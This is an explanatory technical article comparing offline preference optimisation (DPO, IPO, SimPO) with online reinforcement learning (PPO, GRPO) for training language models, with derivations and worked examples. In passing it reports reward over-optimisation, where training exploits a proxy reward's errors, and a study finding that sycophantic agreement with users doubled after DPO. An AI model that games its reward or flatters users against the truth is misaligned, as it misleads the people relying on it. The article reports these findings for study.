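# Offline preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning for language models: over-optimisation, diversity and cost

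## How language models are trained from preferences

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people, or AI systems standing in for them, judge to be better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The two main methods are offline preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning (online RL). Offline preference optimisation trains the model directly on a fixed dataset of ranked answers, and the model generates no new ones during training. In each round of online RL, the current model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

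Offline preference optimisation and online RL both start from the same sort of human judgement and, in theory, aim at the same final model. Offline training is much simpler and takes much less compute, so Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* whether online RL is necessary.

### Ranked answers and the reward model

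A pretrained model makes a poor assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with a three-step recipe that became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

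The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model answers a question where the pretrained model might just continue the text. But people have to write every example, and imitation doesn't teach the model which of two acceptable answers is better.

The next step is therefore to collect comparisons. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give either an absolute mark (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). OpenAI's labellers ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, which is efficient because a ranking of 9 answers contains 36 pairs. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The judgements are noisy. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other only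 about 73% of the time.

To learn from noisy choices one needs some account of how the choices arise, and most work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

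$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the person prefers either answer. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every prediction the same.

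The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies by treating all disagreement as noise around one shared scale. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, object that a single reward model for all annotators tends to favour the dominant group when groups want different things. Dong and colleagues concede that Bradley-Terry may miss much of human preference but defend it as a useful approximation.

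Developers then train a reward model to estimate the hidden scores. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training minimises, on average over the pairs in the dataset,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is the penalty for giving a low probability to the choice that the person actually made. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two equally the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by 1 point the loss is 1.31. Minimising the loss therefore pulls the scores of preferred answers up relative to rejected ones, hardest where the current ordering is wrong.

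To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 70%. The labellers agreed with one another at roughly the same rate, so a good part of the error reflects disagreement among people. Every later training step still relies on a score that mispredicts about three in ten human comparisons.

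### The objective that both approaches share

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the language model to produce whatever scores highest. Developers add a brake, because the score is only an estimate. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model under training, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model now gives. The second is a penalty for drift. The KL divergence takes the answers that the trained model produces and averages the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the trained model gives an answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gave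 it. It is zero when the two models behave identically. An answer that the trained model has made 20 times as likely contributes about 3 to that average (the natural logarithm of 20), and so costs about $3\beta$ in reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kinds of answer the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety, since a model trained only to maximise reward would give a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

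This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by $\beta$. $Z(x)$ then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to shift the trained model away from the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives a dull answer 99% of the time and a better one 1% of the time, and the better answer scores 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal trained model gives the better answer 2.7% of the time. This rises to 60% with $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6% with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore turns modest differences in reward into near-certainties, even when those differences are errors of the reward model, while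 a large $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the reference model. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only reweights the reference model's probabilities.

Applying the formula directly is infeasible because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Online RL instead approaches the solution by sampling answers, scoring them, and shifting probability towards those that score well, using algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), the best-known offline method, rearranges the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels and the ranked pairs can train the language model without a separate reward model.

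Dong and colleagues note that, with perfect optimisation, DPO and the two-stage method that uses a reward model give the same result. If their results differ in practice, the cause must be limited data, imperfect optimisation, or the source of the answers the model learns from.

### Offline, online and the settings between

Tang and colleagues compared offline and online training using the same loss function, prompts and set of tunable parameters, to isolate the effect of where the answers came from. The offline runs used answers from a fixed dataset, while the online runs used answers written by the model being trained.

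Data is on-policy if the current version of the model produced it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as an older version, another model or a person. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, point out that even answers from the model's own starting version count as off-policy once training has changed the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish these terms from online and offline, which describe whether training keeps gathering new interactions or works from a fixed dataset. Online training usually uses on-policy data and offline training usually uses off-policy data, but there are exceptions. For instance, when PPO makes several updates on one batch of answers, the training is still online, but by the last update the answers come from a slightly outdated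 model.

Semi-online training falls between offline and online training. A recent copy of the model writes the answers, and developers refresh that copy at intervals. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole range with $s$, the number of updates between refreshes. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, when every batch comes from the latest model, and offline when $s$ is infinite and the copy never changes. The paper's semi-online runs used values of 5, 10 and 100.

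The distinction between offline and online training does not depend on the algorithm, although people often use "DPO" as shorthand for offline training. The DPO loss needs two answers and a judgement of which is better, and it works the same way whoever wrote the answers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes an online version of DPO by Guo and colleagues, in which the current model writes two answers, a second language model picks the better one, and a DPO update follows at once. PPO is harder to use offline because it is designed to learn from the model's own samples, and Tang and colleagues saw no clear way to run it on a fixed dataset.

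### Fresh answers and a fresh judge

"Online" can mean that the language model generates new answers during training, or that the system that scores them is updated during training. The last step of the InstructGPT recipe is online only in the first sense. The language model generates answers to be scored, called rollouts, throughout training. The reward model that scores them was trained on comparisons that people had made beforehand, and it stays fixed while the language model trains against it.

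The usual online run receives no more human information than an offline run on the same comparisons. Tang and colleagues stress how much this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a game, for example, returns the true score for each new move. Trying new moves is obviously useful in that setting. A fixed reward model can only estimate the score of a new answer by extrapolating from old data, and in 2024 it was an open question whether generating new answers would help much.

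Researchers disagree about whether to call this arrangement online or offline. Gao and colleagues report that the field has no agreed definition. They count training as online when feedback on new answers arrives during training, and they accept a reward model's score as feedback. They also cite the opposing view in Guo and Xiong's *Alignment Guidebook* (2024), that RLHF against a static reward model is offline because such a model cannot go on representing the real judge. Mukherjee and colleagues follow that usage and apply "offline RLHF" to PPO and GRPO with a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction formally. In its offline setting, the starting model supplies all the answers for comparison and the fitted reward never influences the data. In its online setting, each round gathers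 a new comparison on answers from the current model, then refits the reward on everything collected so far. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes online RLHF as improving the reward model and the language model together.

| Arrangement | Answers | Judge | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on an existing dataset | Written before training | Labels already in the dataset | Offline |
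| PPO or GRPO against a fixed reward model | Fresh | Trained once on old comparisons, then frozen | Online for Gao and colleagues, offline for Mukherjee and colleagues |
| GRPO with an automatic check of correctness | Fresh | A rule, such as matching a known answer | Online |
| RLHF in rounds | Fresh in each round | Refitted in each round on new comparisons | Online |

The stricter definition is hard to meet because human judgement is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes an online problem that developers handle offline: ideally a person would judge every answer, but the cost leads developers to use a dataset collected in advance. Dong and colleagues call training offline if nobody can consult the preference judge while it runs, but in their own experiments they replace that judge with a model trained on public preference data. InstructGPT also falls between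 offline and online training. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the comparison and training steps indefinitely, but most of their comparisons covered answers from the supervised models, and only some covered answers from models already trained with PPO.

A reward model can become outdated as training changes the language model's answers. Dong and colleagues cite results from Anthropic in which the trained model gave its answers, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times the probability that the starting model gave them. That is a factor of about 70 billion, though over an answer of 200 tokens it amounts to only about 13% more probability per token. A reward model trained on the starting model's answers is then scoring a kind of text it rarely saw in training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*,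 list this as one of two common explanations for why RLHF goes wrong, since the reward model may give high scores to poor answers that are unlike its training data. The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current model's answers.

A verifiable reward is an automatic check of correctness. It avoids this problem because it isn't learned from training data that the model's outputs could come to differ from. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one and treats equivalent forms, such as 2/4 and 1/2, as equal. Such checks exist only for tasks with definite correct answers, so they used a reward model for open-ended requests.

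### From PPO to verifiable rewards

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and reached language models by 2019, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising text. InstructGPT made it the standard way to train assistants in 2022. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. DPO followed in 2023 and spread quickly among developers of open models, helped, according to Dong and colleagues, by a public project named Zephyr that published a full guide. In 2024 several groups, including Tang and colleagues, compared offline and online training to see what was lost by using the simpler offline method. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO came into wide use in 2025 after its success in training models that reason at length before answering. Verifiable rewards are common in that setting. By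 2026 developers often used offline and online training in the same pipeline. Zhao and colleagues describe recent systems that combine supervised examples, preference optimisation and online RL in successive stages.

### Over-optimisation, diversity and cost

Training optimises a proxy reward, which either comes from a reward model or is implicit in a fixed set of rankings. Researchers check it against a gold reward, a better measure of quality that training does not use. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further increases in the proxy reward lower true quality. Tang and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell in both online and offline runs. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

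Diversity is how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Preference training makes high-reward answers more likely, so some loss of diversity is by design, but researchers disagree about how much is lost and at which stage of training. The loss matters for creative work and for hard problems, where sampling many attempts helps little if they are all alike.

Cost covers computation, memory and the price of judgements. According to Dong and colleagues, PPO must hold four models in memory at once: the model being trained, a model that predicts the expected reward, the reward model and the reference model. Online training also has to generate text throughout, while an offline run can reuse a public dataset. Tang and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal KL divergence from the starting model and set computation aside, so an advantage for online training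 in their results does not show that it is worth the extra computation.

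## The case for training on a fixed preference dataset

Supporters of offline training consider reinforcement learning unnecessary because learning to tell preferred responses from rejected ones is a classification problem, which ordinary supervised training handles well. Their position rests on a 2023 result by Rafailov and colleagues, who showed that, under certain assumptions, a classification loss applied to the language model itself has the same optimum as the RLHF objective.

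### Turning a reward into a classification loss

The derivation of DPO starts from the exact solution to the shared objective, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Online RL goes from a known reward towards the ideal model. Rafailov and colleagues went the other way and asked which reward would make a given model ideal. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

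$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The ratio needs only the probabilities that two models assign to one answer, which are cheap to compute. The term with $Z(x)$ is still infeasible to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the two answers in a pair share a prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other, as the Bradley-Terry model does, therefore removes it:

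$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The earlier example of a dull answer and a better one shows this cancellation. If the better answer has a reward of 1 and the dull one a reward of 0, with $\beta = 1$, the ideal model raises the better answer from 1% to 2.67% and lowers the dull one from 99% to 97.33%. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.983 and −0.017. Both are below the true rewards by $\log Z(x)$, which is 0.017, so their difference is still exactly 1.

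DPO then puts the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal model and inserts the difference into the loss that developers use for reward models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. Fitting it to the ranked pairs also trains the language model, so no subsequent reinforcement learning stage is needed.

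Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written as an implicit reward after adding a suitable amount to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. This shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal model, so using only implicit rewards excludes nothing important.

### What one update does

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and we have a pair of 100-token answers. A training step runs both answers through the trained model and the reference model and adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens. The totals might be as follows.

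| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −120 | −118 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −90 | −95 | −5 | −0.5 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the two models were identical. The update moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The strength of the update is $\beta$ multiplied by a weight, which is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering. The weight is 0.33 here, was 0.5 at the start, and would be 0.67 if the gap were 0.7 in the wrong direction.

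Like reward-model training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the most weight to the preference pairs currently ranked most wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

### The "no new information" argument

The theoretical argument against online RL with a fixed reward model is that it adds no evidence about what people want. Everything the reward model contains about the annotators' preferences came from the pairs they ranked. During online training, the language model samples new answers and the reward model scores them, so no new information about those preferences enters. A developer who already has the ranked pairs should therefore do at least as well by training on them directly.

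Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give the argument its formal version, although they set it out as a puzzle, because online methods generally win in practice. The steps form a chain:

$$\text{preferences} \;\rightarrow\; \text{ranked pairs} \;\rightarrow\; \text{reward model} \;\rightarrow\; \text{trained model}$$

By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no step in such a chain can add information about its starting point. The reward model can lose some of the information in the pairs, for instance by fitting them imperfectly, and later sampling cannot restore it.

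Swamy and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning produces the same language model as training directly on the preference pairs. The result assumes that every candidate reward model scores an answer by the log-probability that some candidate language model would give it, and that every candidate language model has a matching reward model. Fitting a reward model to the pairs then selects the language model whose log-probabilities best explain the choices people made, which is also what direct training does. Reinforcement learning (here with a bonus for variety in place of the penalty for drift) searches for the best model under those scores and arrives at the same one. A similar theorem equates RLHF with DPO when the objective includes a reference model.

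Sampling also contributes nothing in one version of SPIN, an online method that treats human-written answers as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. With a linear loss, the part of the update that comes from the samples averages out to zero, leaving the same update as supervised fine-tuning.

Two common arguments for online learning don't obviously apply to language models. The first, from robotics, is that practice lets a learner discover its own mistakes and learn to recover from them, but a language model that only appends tokens has no obvious way to delete one. The second, from classical theory, is that a reward is simpler than the behaviour it produces, but developers usually build reward models at least as large as the language model.

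The argument is sound as far as information goes, but it doesn't show that online RL is pointless. It doesn't address how easily training can extract the information, and Swamy and colleagues themselves reply that a good reward model may be easier to learn from the pairs than a good policy. It also applies only to a reward model fitted to the same pairs. New human comparisons and automatic checks against known answers both add information. Even with a fixed reward model, an online run can use prompts for which nobody has ranked any answers. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the PPO runs used such prompts and the DPO runs did not.

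### What the equivalence assumes

The reward models and language models under consideration must be equally expressive, which Swamy and colleagues call the most critical assumption. This looks reasonable when both start from the same checkpoint, as they often do, but fails when a developer pairs a small language model with a much larger reward model. The network must also be able to represent the ideal model.

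Both procedures must also reach the true optimum of their losses. Real runs stop early and limit how far the parameters move in other ways. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the derivation of DPO ignores these limits, and that adding them can obscure DPO's link to RLHF.

Swamy and colleagues' equivalence means that both routes have the same set of solutions, however little data there is and however narrow its range. With narrow data, that set can include bad solutions. Reaching the ideal model for people's true preferences requires enough comparison pairs, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a data distribution with full support, meaning that every answer the model might give has some chance of appearing in a comparison. Real datasets lack full support, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case in which an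 offline loss then lets the model drift without limit from the reference model.

### Changing the loss and keeping the dataset

Many datasets contain two answers per prompt and a single judgement. If 60% of people would prefer answer A, a dataset with one label records the preference as unanimous. The DPO loss on that pair keeps falling however wide the gap between the implicit rewards becomes. Hu and colleagues show that in this case the exact minimiser of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. The penalty for drifting from the reference model has in effect vanished, so any limit on drift has to come from training details such as early stopping.

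Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with this by setting a finite target. It is derived from a different objective, which rewards the probability of winning a comparison directly instead of a Bradley-Terry score, and subtracts $\tau$ times the KL divergence. The result is a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

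With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5. In the worked example above, the difference between the two log-ratios is 7, so IPO would reduce it, while DPO would keep increasing it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO keeps the trained model's relative probabilities near those of the reference model, whereas minimising the DPO loss may not. The drawback is that IPO gives every pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO strengthens the training signal for pairs whose answers are nearly equal in quality and weakens it for pairs with an obvious winner.

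SimPO addresses a different weakness, which is also visible in the example. The DPO loss treats that pair as correctly ordered, but the trained model still finds the rejected answer far more probable than the preferred one (−95 against −118). The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, which plays no part when the model generates text. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked the training pairs of a DPO model and found that the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of them. Their loss uses that average as the reward and drops the reference model:

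$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Dividing by length matters because longer answers accumulate a lower total log-probability. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model drifted towards long, poor answers. In the worked example, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the SimPO loss is 1.67, a strong signal that the ordering is still wrong.

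In Meng and colleagues' 2024 tests on Mistral-7B, SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which uses 805 prompts, an AI judge and a correction for length. DPO won 15.1%, IPO 11.8% and the fine-tuned starting model 8.4%. But SimPO is not derived from the shared objective and has no explicit penalty for drift. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate and varied data, and report that drift stayed low. Hu and colleagues warn that SimPO can never be safely trained to convergence because it has no reference model.

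### A theory of offline losses, and a rejoinder to online results

The equivalence with RLHF gives only weak support for offline training, because its conditions rarely hold exactly. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) defends offline training without relying on that equivalence. It treats DPO, IPO and related methods as ways of minimising a loss on a fixed dataset, and examines when a low loss guarantees a good model. It compares the trained model with one that would minimise the expected loss on every possible pair of answers. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, the latter is also the optimal model for the objective that DPO shares with RLHF.

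They prove a limit on how far the trained model can be from that yardstick, measured by KL divergence. The limit depends on four quantities:

- the amount by which the trained model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss
- a coverage constant, which is small when the dataset contains the kinds of answer that the yardstick model would give
- the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the model moves away from the optimum
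- the range of the log-ratio differences, which enters exponentially

IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas DPO's logistic loss flattens as the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses grows, so DPO's guarantee weakens as the model moves further from the reference model.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Quality at first rose at a similar rate under DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss. The DPO runs peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the IPO runs maintained their quality. By the end, the average log-ratio difference was about 73 for DPO and under 5 for IPO, and the estimated curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. IPO also did consistently better with a reference model than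 without one.

This is evidence that changing the loss can prevent one failure of offline training, but not that IPO gives the best finished model. IPO did worse than DPO in the Mistral test above, and Hu and colleagues found the same with Llama 3 8B in 2025. In their theoretical work, Agarwal and colleagues accept that when human preferences don't reduce to a single score, offline losses of this type cannot in general reach the best achievable model, and they deliberately use a weaker standard.

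Hu and colleagues argue that the field has judged offline training by its early methods, since most comparisons that favour online training used DPO or a close relative. They prove that these methods share a defect. The losses depend only on how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, so they push it away even on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Any such method that improves answers where the reference model is weak must therefore worsen some answers where it is strong. Their alternative, EXPO, avoids this. One version trains the model's implied preference between two answers towards a weighted average of the human preference and the reference model's own. On AlpacaEval 2, with length controlled, it won 20.3% of comparisons, while DPO won 16.7% and IPO won 13.3%.

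Those experiments compare EXPO with other offline losses, not with online RL, so Hu and colleagues claim only that better offline methods might close the gap. Tang and colleagues' comparison is also a problem for their argument because it used the same loss online and offline. A defective loss could explain an online advantage there only if it did more damage on fixed data than on fresh data. Hu and colleagues add that new preference losses remain useful in online and iterative training, and that the simplicity of offline training will keep it attractive for prototypes and for groups with little computing power.

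### Simpler runs and data that stays put

DPO removes three components of PPO-based RLHF: the reward model, the generation of answers during training, and the value network, which predicts the expected reward as a baseline for judging each answer. Rafailov and colleagues link the value network to the $Z(x)$ term. Without some estimate of that term, the updates can be very noisy, and a learned estimate is hard to train. DPO needs no estimate because the term cancels. Because the answers in the dataset never change, a developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them.

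In their 2023 experiments, DPO was simpler than PPO and also gave better results. They trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and people chose DPO summaries over PPO summaries 58% of the time. They had barely tuned DPO's $\beta$. Later comparisons have mostly favoured online methods, and Swamy and colleagues describe that advantage as robust across academic, industrial and open-source tests.

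The claim that DPO needs little tuning has also weakened. Meng and colleagues call tuning crucial for every offline method they tried. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried five learning rates for DPO before settling on one for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

Repeatability is a stronger argument for a fixed dataset. With the same data, code and settings, an offline run trains on the same answers each time, whereas an online run generates its own training data, so a small early difference changes what the model later learns from. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study based on OLMo 2 by a group outside Ai2, matched Ai2's logged DPO settings except for the starting model and some names and file paths, and its run had the same 2,905 steps. The group found no public log of the settings for the online stages. The names of Ai2's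 experiments included learning rates of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$, while the published commands used $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The contrast between the offline and online stages is partly due to record-keeping, and matching settings don't prove that the resulting models behave alike.

A fixed dataset also lets a developer read, filter and count the training examples before training. With GRPO, an online RL method, a developer can't even know in advance which prompts will affect the model, because a prompt has no effect if all the sampled answers to it score the same. *WildTrace* (2026), which tests methods for detecting training data, therefore had to record which prompts produced a learning signal during its 450-step GRPO run. Its DPO stage was one pass over a published dataset on eight GPUs.

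Inspecting a preference dataset does not reveal every problem, however. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement, the habit of going along with the user, more than doubled in Ai2's Olmo 3 7B after DPO and persisted through the online stage. As the title indicates, the data looked neutral, so reading it would probably not have given a warning. The fixed dataset did allow a diagnosis afterwards. Retraining separately on each of its two main parts, which had 125,000 pairs each, showed that one produced more sycophancy than the other.

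### Where open developers use DPO

Ai2's recipes for Tülu 3 (2024), OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), earlier work, including the Tülu 3 report, treated preference training mainly as a way to match human values and preferences. For Olmo 3, Ai2 instead used it to make the model more capable, including at reasoning, once supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping.

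This change relies on Delta Learning, a method based on the premise that a preference pair is useful mainly because of the difference in quality between its two answers, whatever the quality of either. A model that already writes as well as the examples in its training set learns little from imitating them. Ai2 therefore paired such examples with clearly worse answers, so that the model could still learn to improve from the contrast. For the other main part of the Instruct model's DPO dataset, Ai2 used GPT-4.1 to choose preferred and rejected answers from those generated by a pool of 23 open models. Most of this data is therefore off-policy, and developers can use it to draw on the abilities of many models without running any of them during training.

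All three recipes continue training after DPO. The OLMo 2 report attributes notable further gains to the online stage that follows, and WildTrace's GRPO run also started from Olmo 3's DPO checkpoint.

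## The case for training on the model's own fresh outputs

Supporters of online training argue that stages like the final one in Ai2's recipes provide feedback on the model's current behaviour, which a fixed dataset lacks.

### One cycle of online training

Each cycle starts with a batch of prompts, which don't need to come with answers. The current model answers them, and a judge scores its answers. The training program turns each score into an advantage, the amount by which an answer did better or worse than expected. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model answers the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of updates.

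Weighting updates by raw scores would push the model in the same direction on average, but with far more noise. If a reward model scores a poor answer 7 and a good one 8, the update pushes both up almost equally, and the good answer gains only slowly. Subtracting an expected score of 7.5 changes the weights to −0.5 and +0.5.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017, gets the expected score from a value network, a second model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. If it predicts 0.3 and the answer receives a reward of 1, the advantage is about 0.7. The value network updates its prediction after every token, so PPO can give more credit to the tokens where the predicted reward rose.

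Generating answers is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates on each batch. To allow for how far the model has changed since it wrote the answers, PPO uses the ratio $\rho_t$, which is the probability that the model now gives token $t$ divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. For each token, the update maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

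where $A_t$ is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, and a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, there is nothing more to gain from that token once its probability passes 12%. If its advantage is negative, the pressure stops below 8%. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, derives this objective step by step from the policy gradient theorem, the standard result on improving an expected reward from samples. Clipping limits how far the model moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference model over the whole run.

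Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average as the expected score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24 and the model's four answers are 408, 398, 418 and 408. An automatic check gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update then makes every token in the first and last answers more likely and every token in the other two less likely. A different mix of right and wrong answers to the same prompt would give different advantages.

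| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly penalises a rare failure. It is cruder than PPO in that all the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine sound steps and one mistake, the update makes all ten less likely. Over many samples, the sound steps also appear in correct answers, which offsets much of the damage.

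### Online DPO and AI feedback

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested online DPO, in which a second language model ranks pairs of fresh answers from the model being trained, and the DPO loss uses those rankings. The second model compares each pair in both orders, and the two results are averaged to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first. The procedure also works with other offline losses, such as IPO.

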